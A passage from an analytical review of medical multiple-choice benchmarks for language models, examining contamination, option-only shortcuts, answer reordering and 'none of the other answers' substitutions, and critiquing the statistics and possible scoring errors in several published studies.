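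Balepur and colleagues then gave ten models the full questions. The models did slightly worse on the flagged questions, averaging 73% against 77% across the twelve sets and 76% against 80% on MMLU. They should have done better on those questions if the flagged shortcuts were inflating scores. Dropping the flagged questions did not change the models' ranking.

Luck may explain part of this. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least two of them would choose the correct answer on about 16% of questions. Their guesses at the question would usually be wrong, so BenchMarker would flag a shortcut that didn't exist. The comparison of guessed and actual questions is also imperfect, since GPT-5, the best of the models tried as judges, agreed with human annotators on 82% of items. And a cue can raise a model's score only on questions it would otherwise get wrong. Strong models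 get few questions wrong, so the effect on their scores can only be small.

### Rebuilding the question from its options

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for contamination by asking their models to guess each question in their free-response test from its four options. They gave the models only these options and the kind of exam they came from. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each guess had the same meaning as the original question.

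Qwen 3.7 Plus rebuilt 26.8% of the questions and GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9%. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of the twelve models in the main comparison, rebuilt 9.3%. Models with higher exam scores generally rebuilt more questions (a correlation of 0.87). This could be because they had memorised more questions or because they were better at working out a question from its options.

The invented chest list shows how inference can look like memory. A model that had never seen the question could write, "A patient has sudden pain on the right side of the chest and absent breath sounds. What is the diagnosis?" A judge would probably accept this as a match. But nothing in the list indicates that the patient is 24 or that the pain began this morning, so a rebuilt question with those details would be much better evidence of memory.

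Nananukul and Kejriwal had two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 check 120 of the accepted reconstructions for distinctive details from the original questions. Neither run found any, and both rated 107 of the reconstructions as inferable from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge. However, the models reconstructing the questions had been prompted to write a minimal stem and invent no patient details, so they may have left out details they remembered.

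Of almost 31,000 reconstructions, only 15 shared a run of 13 or more words with the original question, and the judge accepted just two of those. Models also rarely completed a question verbatim when they saw its first half. Together, these results make large-scale word-for-word recall unlikely.

### How much contamination could explain

If models depended on remembered questions, they should do much worse on the ones they cannot rebuild. The difference was modest with the options shown and larger without them:

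| Average accuracy of twelve models | Questions the model rebuilt | Questions it did not rebuild | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| With options | 88.4% | 81.0% | 7.4 |
| Without options | 62.9% | 48.4% | 14.5 |

Memory could have raised the strongest models' total scores only slightly. Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 94.0% on the questions it rebuilt and 88.0% on the others. Even if memory caused the whole difference, the model's overall score without it would fall only from 89.6% to 88.0%.

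Some of the difference probably arises because some questions are easier both to answer and to rebuild. To allow for this, Nananukul and Kejriwal compared how different models did on the same question. The link between rebuilding a question and answering it correctly then almost disappeared, with an odds ratio of 1.07 (1 would mean no link) and a p-value of 0.43.

These results are evidence against the idea that models score well only on questions they can reproduce, but they do not rule out contamination. A model might remember which diagnosis goes with a case and still be unable to reconstruct the case from the four options, so the 88.0% could include remembered answers.

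BenchMarker instead searches the web for each question. It found 45% of its MMLU sample online, often on flashcard and tutoring sites for student exams. The ten models averaged 85% on the MMLU questions it found and 75% on the rest. Memorization could explain the gap, but the questions that people copy onto study sites may also be easier or cover better-known facts. Averaged over all twelve sets, the gap was only about 2 points. The search also missed many questions that human annotators could find online, so the rest probably included some contaminated questions, which would make the gap look smaller.

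### An exam on an organ that does not exist

For the Glianorex exam, Griot and colleagues had a physician write a short account of the invented organ's discovery, anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this account into a textbook of about 35,000 words and wrote questions from its subsections. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 264 questions and Claude wrote 224. Each model also translated its questions into French. Griot and colleagues shuffled the options to spread the correct answers evenly over the four letters.

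To see how models could average 64% on this exam, Griot and colleagues tested the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 on the answer options alone. It scored 46.5%, compared with 70.1% on the full questions, so it kept nearly half of its lead over chance without the question.

The other half depended on the stem, even though the model knew nothing about the organ. One published question suggests how. It describes a man who works night shifts, drinks alcohol, exercises little and eats poorly, and asks how to manage his Glianorex disease. The correct option includes an exercise plan, help with his body clock, a nutritional supplement and giving up alcohol. A careful reader can match these to the case using general knowledge about health, so some of the 64% reflects sensible reasoning rather than a trick of the exam format.

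Other questions offer no such help. The two physicians who took the exam said many required them to recall invented terms, and that they had resorted to guessing. On some questions, DeepSeek-V3's written reasoning mentioned favoring the most specific option, or the one that looked most like a constructed exam answer. It also included facts from real autoimmune diseases and made-up facts about the organ. The model showed no significant tendency to choose longer options, so option length, a familiar cue, does not explain its score.

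Practice with exam questions may strengthen these habits. Meerkat-7B, a medical model trained only on multiple-choice questions, scored 66% on GPT-4 Turbo's English questions and 57% on Claude's. Mistral 7B, the model it was built from, scored 59% and 54%. The extra training cannot have taught Meerkat anything about the Glianorex. However, Meerkat did no better than Mistral on the French questions.

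### Cues in machine-written questions

Language models wrote the Glianorex exam, so its correct answers and distractors may follow patterns that other language models pick up and physicians do not. The physicians' scores of 27% cannot rule this out, because physicians who missed such patterns would also score low.

The options-only scores give it some support:

| Questions | Model | Accuracy from options alone |
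|---|---|---|
| FreeMedQA | GPT-4o | 37.3% |
| PersianMedQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 35.6% |
| Glianorex, written by language models | DeepSeek-V3 | 46.5% |

The table compares different models as well as different questions, so it cannot prove that the Glianorex options contain more cues. But Balepur and colleagues found a similar weakness in MMLU-Pro, a revision of MMLU with extra distractors written by language models. BenchMarker detected implausible distractors in 17% of MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 7% of MMLU questions.

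Griot and colleagues had two models write the questions to check that the result did not depend on one model's style. GPT-4 Turbo scored 65% on its own English questions and 69% on Claude's, so it had no advantage on questions it had written itself. The two models could still share the same writing habits. The physicians rated the quality of the English in a sample of the questions at almost 7 out of 7, but that rating is little help in judging whether the questions contain hidden cues.

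Research on exams for doctors is also inconclusive. *Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine* reports that some studies have raised concerns that machine-written questions are easier than those written by educators, while others found them comparable after careful prompting and expert review. Griot and colleagues suggest a follow-up test with questions based on clinical knowledge published after the models' training ended. If experienced examiners wrote the questions, the test would avoid both remembered answers and the cues that language models leave in their writing.

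## Reordering the answer options

The order of the options should not affect the answer. If a model's answer changes when the options are reordered, either the new order influenced it or the answer varied at random.

### How a preference for a letter changes answers

Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of its letter or its place in the list. A model usually answers a multiple-choice question by giving every possible next token a probability, then using those probabilities to select a letter. The probabilities depend on the medical content of the question, but a model may also favour "A" over "D" regardless of which diagnosis is listed beside each letter.

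Suppose a model first scores the options on the chest question by content, giving pneumothorax 40, pleural effusion 35, pulmonary embolism 15 and pneumonia 10, then adds 10 to whichever option is at A. In the original order, pulmonary embolism is at A and rises to 25, so pneumothorax still has the highest score. If pleural effusion moves to A, it rises to 45 and overtakes pneumothorax. A model that gave pneumothorax 85 would answer correctly in any order. Position bias therefore matters most on questions where the model's top scores are close.

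Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, measured the bias in MedGemma 4B on the MedMCQA validation questions. The correct answer was A on 32.2% of the questions, but the model answered A on 45.9%. With three worked examples in the prompt, it answered A on 76.0%, and its accuracy fell from 47.6% to 35.7%. The strength of the bias can depend on the prompt as well as the model.

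Some of this preference may come from the program that read the replies, which took the first valid letter it found. In one published example, the model was reasoning step by step and had started with option A when it reached the length limit, so the program recorded A as its answer. When Sadanandan and Behzadan skipped the written reply and compared the probabilities the model gave to the four letters, accuracy rose to 51.8% and the preference almost disappeared.

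### How to score a reordered exam

The experimenter reorders the options, records the key's new position and asks the question again. For example, the chest question might now list pleural effusion at A, pneumonia at B, pulmonary embolism at C and pneumothorax, the key, at D. The scoring program has to translate each letter back into a diagnosis before comparing the model's two answers. A model that answers B and then D has chosen pneumothorax twice, while one that answers B both times has switched from pneumothorax to pneumonia.

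Some researchers reorder only the wrong options. The correct answer then keeps its letter, so a model that favours that letter has the same advantage in both versions.

The most common measure is the change in accuracy, but it can miss position bias completely. If the correct options are spread evenly over the letters before and after the shuffle, a model that favours A will gain about as many correct answers as it loses.

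The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model chooses a different option after the change. Suppose that, out of 100 answers, 10 go from right to wrong, 10 from wrong to right and 5 from one wrong answer to another. The flip rate is 25%, although accuracy has not changed. Some flips will be random, like those that would occur if the model retook the unchanged exam.

All-versions accuracy is stricter. It counts a question only if the model gets it right in every version. Consider a model that is right 90% of the time on each of five versions. If its errors are independent, the share of questions it gets right every time is

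0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59, or 59%

If a model scores 90% on each of five versions of a test, the share of questions it answers correctly in every version can range from 90%, if it always misses the same questions, to 50%, if it never misses the same question twice. Adding versions tends to lower this all-versions score. With seven versions and independent errors, it is 48%. A low score can therefore come from random errors alone, and two all-versions scores are comparable only if they cover the same number and kind of versions.

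### GPT-5 with and without the image

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested reordering on 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians had judged to need an image. Five models answered each question with and without its image, with the answer options in their original order and in a random new one. After the reordering, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 32.0% without the images and rose from 66.3% to 70.9% with them.

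Gu and colleagues suggest that models fall back on the position of the options when they cannot see the image, and that the image gives them something steadier to rely on. They accept that the rises may be random. Converting the percentages into numbers of correct answers shows how small the changes are:

| Correct answers out of 175 | No image, original order | No image, new order | With image, original order | With image, new order |
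|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66 | 56 | 116 | 124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 58 | 118 | 123 |
| o3 | 66 | 55 | 108 | 112 |
| o4-mini | 59 | 59 | 103 | 97 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 1 | 81 | 82 |

GPT-4o scored so low without the images because it usually refused to answer.

The paper does not report how many answers switched in each direction, which is required for the McNemar test. GPT-5's net loss of 10 correct answers would be statistically significant (p < 0.05) only if 20 or fewer answers switched between right and wrong, for example 15 lost and 5 gained. Its net gain of 8 would be significant only with 12 or fewer switches. A model guessing without an image could easily switch more often than that. In one published example, on a malformation at the base of the brain, GPT-5 went from wrong to right after the reordering, while o3 went from right to wrong.

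Neither change in GPT-5's score is clearly larger than noise. Without the images, three models' scores all fell after the reordering, which is slightly better evidence of a real effect. However, in the published examples, every model received the same new order, so one unlucky arrangement could have lowered several scores at once.

It is also unclear what the test changed. The paper says that only the wrong options moved, but the correct answer also moved in all three published examples. The original options in those examples are in alphabetical order, which a shuffle would have broken. The shuffle would also have made the list less familiar to a model that had seen the questions in training.

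Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, ran a similar test on a version of Qwen3 14B that they had trained further on medical questions. They reordered only the wrong options in 3,675 machine-written questions, and accuracy fell from 83.6% to 82.5%. They present this as evidence that their model is more robust than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lost 4 to 6 points in Gu and colleagues' test. But the comparison is unfair because those two models were answering image questions without the images.

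### Small effects on text questions

Reordering the options has almost no effect on newer models' MedQA scores. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested four models in July 2026. The study is mainly about open-ended conversations, but it includes 100 MedQA questions in four versions: unchanged, with the options shuffled, with the correct answer replaced by "none of the above" (NOTA), and with the patient's case removed. A program graded the answers by letter, so the scores do not depend on another model's judgement.

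| Model | Correct, original order | Correct, shuffled | Right only in original order | Right only when shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92 | 92 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94 | 98 | 0 | 4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 96 | 95 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96 | 96 | 1 | 1 |

The shuffle had no detectable effect on three of the models. GPT-5.5 gained four points, but this was probably luck. The gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.125), and when Afrasyab repeated the test on 300 questions, no model's accuracy changed by more than 0.7 points.

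These results rule out a large effect of order on these models' MedQA scores. They are weaker evidence that the models have no position bias, because a model that gets 95% of the questions right is rarely unsure. A preference for a particular letter would affect more answers on harder questions.

In *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025) included harder question sets and a weaker model. They compared the original and shuffled option orders on six medical question sets, with three runs of each. DeepSeek V3 averaged 66.7% in the original order and 67.0% after shuffling. Qwen2.5 7B, a much smaller model, averaged 47.1% and 47.8%. The largest change for either model on any one set was about two percentage points.

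Yang and colleagues conclude that the order of the options has no meaningful effect on performance. That holds for average accuracy, but they do not report how often reordering the options changed a model's answer. Qwen2.5 7B got more than half the questions wrong, so it may have changed many answers without changing its score.

### A flip rate of 59%

Two papers from 2026 report much larger effects. In one, Sadanandan and Behzadan found that MedGemma 4B changed its answer on an average of 59.1% of MedMCQA questions across four kinds of reordering. It changed its answer on 36.1% of questions when only the distractors changed places and on 72.9% when every option moved by one letter. A random shuffle cut its accuracy from 47.6% to 27.3%.

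A preference for A cannot explain such a large fall. Because A is correct on 32.2% of the questions, a model could score 47.6% by answering about 23% of them correctly in any option order and writing A for the rest. After an even shuffle, A would be correct on 25% of the questions, and the model would still score about 42%.

Another experiment in the same paper also conflicts with the 27.3%. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested MedGemma 4B on 1,000 of the questions with the answer options in four orders, then matched the letters it chose to the original options. Its accuracy averaged 45.1% across the four orders, only slightly below its score on the full set in the original order.

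One possible explanation is that the program in the first experiment did not translate the letters. The result for moved distractors fits this well. Accuracy was 47.6% before and after, yet 36.1% of the answers counted as flips. If the model had chosen the same option every time and the program had compared only the letters, none of the correct answers would have counted as flips, because the key stayed where it was. But swapping two of the three distractors would have changed the letter on about two-thirds of the wrong answers. Since 52.4% of the answers were wrong, the flip rate would have been about 35%.

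There is also evidence against a scoring error. In one published example, the correct answer moves from B to A, the model chooses B both times, and its second choice is marked wrong, as it should be. The paper's text also reports a fall of 8.9 points when the distractors were moved, but its table shows no change. Because of these contradictions, the 59.1% is not a reliable estimate even for MedGemma 4B, a small model from 2025. The model does seem sensitive to order, since its answers in the four-order experiment agreed only 70% of the time on average.

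### Falls of 27 to 45 points for GPT-4o-mini

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) report the other large effect in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*. They tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 200 questions from each of three sets, once with the options in their original order and once in a random new order. Accuracy fell by 44.5 points on MedQA, 27 on MedMCQA and 45 on the medical parts of MMLU. On MedQA, the model chose the same option in both orders only 28.5% of the time, barely more than if it had chosen at random.

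An ordinary preference for certain letters would lower the accuracy of a model with these scores by a few points at most. A drop this large would require GPT-4o-mini to link particular questions with particular letters, for example by memorizing that the answer to the chest question is B. It would then answer B regardless of which diagnosis was now listed there.

An error in converting letters between the two orders could produce a similar result. Suppose GPT-4o-mini chose the same option in both orders, but the program compared its letter from the new order with the answer key for the old one. A random shuffle leaves an option at its old letter one time in four, so accuracy would appear to be about 25%.

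The program could also have translated the letters in the wrong direction. If shuffling moves the option at A to B, the one at B to C and the one at C to A, an answer of B should translate back to A, but a program that applied the moves forwards would turn it into C. The translation is still correct when an option stays in place or swaps with one other, which happens half the time in random shuffles of four options. The apparent accuracy would therefore be a little over half the true accuracy, or about 40% to 45% here.

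| Question set | Original order | New order, as reported | Expected if letters were not translated | Expected if translated in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 76.5% | 32.0% | 25% | 42% |
| MedMCQA | 69.5% | 42.5% | 25% | 40% |
| MMLU, medical parts | 86.0% | 41.0% | 25% | 45% |

With 200 questions per set, chance could move the expected figures by six or seven points. Translating in the wrong direction would fit the MedMCQA and MMLU results, but the MedQA result lies between the two predictions. A scoring error could therefore produce drops of this size, though neither simple version of the error fits all three sets.

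Xu and colleagues do not describe how they translated the letters. For the commercial models, they also stored only the answer letters, not the written reasoning, which would probably have named the chosen option. Repeating the test and recording the text of each chosen option could show whether the result is correct. Even if it is, it concerns one model from 2024, and the newer models that Afrasyab tested show no similar result.

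### Consistency across seven versions

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, measured consistency directly. Their paper, presented at the computational linguistics conference EACL in March 2026, covers eleven models and 3,154 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MMLU. Each question has seven versions:

- the original multiple-choice question
- the same question with the key always at D
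- options with no letters
- options with Roman numerals
- an instruction to select the three wrong options
- a NOTA option in place of the key
- free response

Six of the models show the range of results:

| Model | Average accuracy | Right in all seven versions | Same answer in all seven versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 58.0% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 45.6% | 50.7% |
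| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7% | 54.1% | 61.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 35.8% | 39.8% |
| MedGemma 4B | 52.1% | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.6% | 6.3% | 9.2% |

Average accuracy doesn't show how often a model gets a question right in every version. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B have almost the same average, but GPT-OSS-120B's all-versions score is 8.5 percentage points higher. MedGemma 4B has a higher average than Gemma 3 4B, its general-purpose counterpart, but is less consistent.

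If GPT-5-mini's errors had been independent across versions, it would have got only about 30% of the questions right in all seven. It got 58.0%, so its errors tend to fall on the same questions. All-versions accuracy cannot exceed accuracy on the hardest version, which for GPT-5-mini was the NOTA version, at 64.1%.

The order of the options seems to explain little of this inconsistency. When a model changed its answer in only one of the seven versions, the cause was usually the "none of the above" option, the instruction to select wrong options or the free-response format. Only one version changed the order, and it always put the correct answer at D, so it would have helped any model that tends to choose D.

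Cocchieri and colleagues ran each version once. They used the default temperature for the reasoning models, which include the top three in the table, so some of those models' changes may be random.

### Averaging over several orders

Experimenters can reduce the effect of position bias by asking each question with its options in several orders. For a question with four options, four orders are enough if each option appears once at each letter. The experimenter can then average the accuracy over the four orders or take the option the model chose most often as its answer.

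In the earlier example, where the option at A gets 10 extra points, the model chooses the correct answer, pneumothorax, in three of the four orders and pleural effusion in one. Its average accuracy on the question is 75%, but a vote across the four orders selects the correct answer. Averaging estimates how well the model does in a typical order, while voting measures how well it does when its choices are combined. Voting takes four times as many runs as asking once.

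In Sadanandan and Behzadan's four-order experiment, voting across the orders raised MedGemma 4B's accuracy from an average of 45.1% to 49.0%. The gain over asking once in the original order may be smaller, because the model scored 47.6% on the full set in that order. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that disagreement between the orders could also be a warning, with the model declining to answer when its votes are split.

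Reordering the options cannremove a cue that moves with an option, such as its length. A model that has memorized the wording of the correct answer, and not just its letter, will also pick it in any position. If a model picks the same option after reordering, that rules out reliance on the letter, but the model may still be using another shortcut.

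## Replacing the correct answer with "none of the other answers"

In this test, the experimenter replaces the correct option with "none of the other answers" (NOTA). The chest question would then offer pulmonary embolism, NOTA, pneumonia and pleural effusion. The patient still has a pneumothorax, but that diagnosis is no longer listed, so the model has to choose NOTA to be correct.

This test hides the correct answer, as the free-response test does, but keeps the multiple-choice format. A program can make the change and grade the replies by letter.

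### A test for memorized answers

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, proposed the substitution to separate reasoning from memory in any subject. A model that saw a question in training may link it to the words of the correct answer. Once those words are gone, the link no longer helps, and the model has to reject each remaining option.

The researchers tried this replacement on 13,346 questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and on 950 questions from Spanish university-entrance exams that had never been public. A script removed questions that already had an option such as "all of the above". For the rest, the researchers assumed that "none of the other answers" was correct because the other options were written to be wrong.

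The prompt asked for a letter and nothing else. On the English MMLU questions, the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 66% to 30%. Sánchez Salido and colleagues describe this as a loss of 57%, which is the average of the models' relative falls. Five of the models show the range:

| Model | Original | With NOTA | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 12 | 17% |
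| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 24 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 26 | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 46 | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 57 | 86% |

Six of the sixteen models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so they must have been avoiding NOTA. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that they did so because exams often include an option like this, but it is seldom correct.

The evidence that memorization caused the falls is weaker. Scores fell by a smaller proportion on the unpublished exams (50%) than on MMLU (57%), as expected if contamination were the cause, but the two sets also differ in subject and difficulty. According to the paper's abstract, scores fell further on questions in their original language than on translations, but the averages show slightly larger falls on the translations. Scores on MMLU, which was written in English, fell by 57% in English and 58%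 in Spanish. Scores on the Spanish exams fell by 49.8% in Spanish and 50.2% in English.

### The "Reassurance" question

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues brought the method to medicine in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a short paper published in *JAMA Network Open* in August 2025. They replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with NOTA and had a clinician check whether NOTA was now the right answer. It was right in 68 questions, which they used as the test.

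Their published example concerns a newborn whose foot turns inward. Dolan (2025), in *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, explains that this is a typical case of metatarsus adductus, which usually corrects itself. The original correct answer is "Reassurance", meaning that the doctor tells the parents the foot needs no treatment. The altered version replaces that option with "None of the other answers" but leaves the case and the right advice unchanged. A model that decides against treatment now has to recognize that no other option fits this decision and choose the replacement.

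Bedi and colleagues tested six models in March and April 2025, with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Each model answered the same 68 questions in both forms:

| Model | Correct, original | Correct, with NOTA | Net loss | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 (92.6%) | 57 (83.8%) | 6 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 (95.6%) | 54 (79.4%) | 11 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (?) | 60 (88.2%) | 42 (61.8%) | 18 | 26.5 |
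| Gemini 2.0 Flash (?) | 63 (92.6%) | 40 (58.8%) | 23 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o (?) | 58 (85.3%) | 33 (48.5%) | 25 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 (80.9%) | 29 (42.6%) | 26 | 38.2 |

The two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had the smallest drops in score. The question marks are there because the paper identifies the other models inconsistently.

### Errors in the published figures

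Bedi and colleagues number their models from 1 to 6, but their table and text disagree about three of them. Models 3, 4 and 5 lose 18, 23 and 25 questions in the table, but 23, 25 and 18 in the text. The table's rows run from the smallest loss to the largest, so sorting the results without moving the model numbers would produce this mismatch. If that happened, GPT-4o lost 18 questions, Claude 23 and Gemini 25. But the mistake could equally be in the text.

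The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* reports the drop for GPT-4o given in the paper's table, 36.8 points, while Dolan reports the figure in its text, just over 25. Until someone corrects the paper, readers can't use it to tell whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled the change better.

The text also calls the falls "relative", but they are percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B lost 26 of its 55 correct answers, a relative fall of 47%, but the paper reports 38.24%. The same passage wrongly describes each model's net loss of correct answers as the number of questions it got wrong. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* repeated this error, giving six wrong answers for DeepSeek and 26 for Llama instead of 11 and 39.

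The confidence intervals seem to come from a different set of questions. With 68 questions, any fall in accuracy is a multiple of 1/68. But DeepSeek-R1's interval runs from 2.70 to 18.92 percentage points, which is 2/74 to 14/74, and the ends of the other five intervals are also multiples of 1/74. Perhaps an earlier version of the test had 74 questions and nobody recalculated the intervals.

Bedi and colleagues report that even the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, declined by a statistically significant amount. For DeepSeek-R1, which had a net loss of six correct answers, significance depends on how many answers switched in each direction, which they do not publish. If six went from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.03. If seven went from right to wrong and one from wrong to right, p = 0.07. The other five models' declines are significant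 however the answers switched. For example, o3-mini got only three of the original questions wrong, so at most three answers could have gone from wrong to right, and p could not be higher than about 0.01.

The main finding holds despite the careless arithmetic, though it is harder to interpret. In early 2025, several widely used models lost a quarter to a third of the test's total marks, or more, when NOTA replaced the right answer.

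### The argument from unchanged reasoning

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should score the same on both versions, because both require the same clinical reasoning. A drop in score would therefore suggest that the model had been matching patterns, for example by linking an inward-turning foot with the word "reassurance".

This works for a candidate who is sure of an answer before looking at the options, since they lose nothing when it is removed from the list. Many good candidates instead narrow the diagnosis down to two or three possibilities and use the options to choose between them, which is partial knowledge, not pattern matching as Bedi and colleagues mean it. The free-response results suggest that models often do the same.

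Even a model that reasons well might avoid NOTA, and most of the possible reasons can now be checked against data.

### When another option is still defensible

The correct answer only has to be the best option on the list. If the experimenter removes it, a model that picks the best remaining option has arguably followed the instructions. For example, if the chest question asked for the next step and NOTA replaced "chest X-ray", a sensible doctor might well choose "give oxygen".

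The clinician's check is the main reply to this objection, and it is a good but limited one. It also shows how common the problem could be, since 32 of the 100 altered questions failed the check. The paper mentions only one clinician, so we can't tell how many of the remaining 68 questions a second clinician would have rejected.

Larger studies tend to skip clinical review of the altered questions. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on three question sets with this substitution and reports no such review. With three distractors, GPT-5.2 Chat chose NOTA on 74.0% of MedQA questions but only 50.7% of cases from *JAMA* Clinical Challenges, a journal series for doctors. Guo and colleagues conclude that models become less cautious as cases become more realistic.

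But every one of those journal cases ends by asking what the doctor would do next, and that kind of question is the most likely to have a second defensible answer. On the British exam questions, removing the options likewise hurt GPT-4's answers about managing patients much more than its diagnoses. The journal cases are also harder in their original form, with GPT-5.2 Chat scoring 78.5% on them and 92.2% on MedQA. I expect some mixture of the two explanations, but without a clinician's review of the distractors, nobody can say how much of the 50% failure rate is due to the model.

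### Reluctance to choose NOTA

Avoiding NOTA can be a sound strategy on an ordinary exam. Suppose a student's reading of a case favours NOTA over the best listed option by four to one, but NOTA has been correct in only one in ten of the past questions that offered it. Those are odds of one to nine:

4/1 × 1/9 = 4/9

The listed option is still the better bet. Habitually choosing it is a shortcut, but a different one from memorizing answers, and a fall in the score does not show which of the two caused it.

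The opposite habit is just as much of a problem. NOTA is correct in every altered question, so a model that always chose it would score 100% without knowing any medicine. Guo and colleagues' results for two Llama models show how far this can distort a comparison. Both saw MedQA questions with four distractors:

| Model | Chose the key when it was present | Chose NOTA when it replaced the key |
|---|---|---|
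| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.8% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 29.8% |

The larger model clearly has more medical knowledge, yet the smaller one scores more than twice as high on the NOTA questions. This seems to be because the smaller model is more likely to choose NOTA, not because it reasons better.

An experimenter could measure a model's willingness to choose "none of the other answers" by adding that option to the original questions, keeping the correct answer on the list, and counting how often the model wrongly chooses the added option. Bedi and colleagues report no such control.

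This change also affects models' relative scores more than adding "all of the above" as a fifth option does. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), the correlation between models' scores before and after the change was 0.869 for "none of the above" and 0.990 for "all of the above".

Telling models that NOTA can be correct does not always help. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) describes prompts with worked examples in which "none of the above" was the answer. Apart from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, no model scored above 48.5%. The title suggests another explanation, that a model may compare the options and choose whichever fits the case best. Such a model would tend not to choose "none of the above", because those words don't describe any specific case.

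The wording of the replacement option matters too. On the journal cases, GPT-5.2 Chat chose the replacement about half the time when it was "None of the Above", 25% of the time when it was "I don't know" and 20% of the time when it was "I need assistance", although the distractors were the same. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that pattern matching alone doesn't explain the failures. They suspect that training on human feedback makes models too eager to give a definite answer, but they did not test this. The three phrases also differ in meaning, and a model that is sure the listed options are wrong has no reason to choose "I don't know".

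### Rejecting every option

A model only has to recognise pneumothorax to answer the original chest question. But to choose NOTA, it has to rule out embolism, pneumonia and effusion, and it can get any of them wrong.

Guo and colleagues varied the number of distractors, which makes it possible to see this effect. The last column below shows what would happen if a model wrongly accepted each distractor one time in ten, independently of the others:

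| Distractors | GPT-5.2 Chat, key present | GPT-5.2 Chat, NOTA in its place | Expected with 90% success per distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5% | 92.0% | 90% |
| 2 | 93.2% | 79.8% | 81% |
| 3 | 92.2% | 74.0% | 73% |
| 4 | 90.5% | 65.0% | 66% |

The match is close. With a single distractor, GPT-5.2 Chat chose NOTA almost as reliably as it chose the key, so it has no strong general tendency to avoid NOTA. Most of its 25-point gap on the full list could come from small errors that add up. The model also had to answer immediately, without written reasoning, so it had little opportunity to check the options one by one.

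If this is the difficulty, written reasoning should help, and on average it did. Across the 17 models, asking for it raised the NOTA score on MedQA with three distractors by 4.0 points, and the ordinary score by only 0.7. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini had only small losses, which fits the same explanation.

Some marks for choosing NOTA are also undeserved. A model that mistook the pneumothorax for a strained muscle would not find its diagnosis among the options either, and it would get the mark for choosing NOTA. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) reports such cases on non-medical questions with the option "Something else". Of GPT-4o's multiple-choice responses that had a wrong answer, wrong reasoning or both, about 11% correctly chose that option through faulty reasoning.

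### Questions the model first answered correctly

A model may fail a NOTA question because it lacks the medical knowledge needed to answer it. Experimenters can largely rule this out by scoring only the questions that the model answered correctly in their original form.

Bedi and colleagues do not report this score, but their totals limit what it could be. Llama 3.3 70B must have missed at least 26 of the 55 questions it first got right. If it guessed blindly whenever it did not know the answer, only about four of those 55 were lucky guesses. Not knowing the answer therefore explains few of these misses, though the model may have recognised some of the remaining correct answers when they were listed without being able to produce them itself.

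In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a much larger test from October 2026. They replaced the correct answer with "none of the above" in 2,382 questions from four medical datasets and tested 23 models, all of which had to choose an answer without written reasoning. Some, such as Jev, are decision models, which score a list of candidate answers instead of writing text.

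Accuracy fell for 21 of the 23. Du and colleagues also count the answers that changed between right and wrong, so the losses and gains can be separated:

| Model | Original | With NOTA | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | NOTA score on questions first answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 82.3% | 65.9% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 70.5% |
| D3-27B | 82.5% | 67.0% | 17.4% | 1.9% | 70.1% |
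| Qwen 3.8 27B | 78.6% | 68.4% | 13.0% | 2.8% | 72.8% |
| Jev-1.14 | 77.7% | 66.3% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 71.0% |
| Baichuan-M3-235B | 72.1% | 51.1% | 23.4% | 2.4% | 54.8% |

All the figures are averages over the four datasets, weighted equally. Equal weighting lowers the values in the last column, because a dataset on which a model got few questions right counts as much as one on which it got nearly all of them right.

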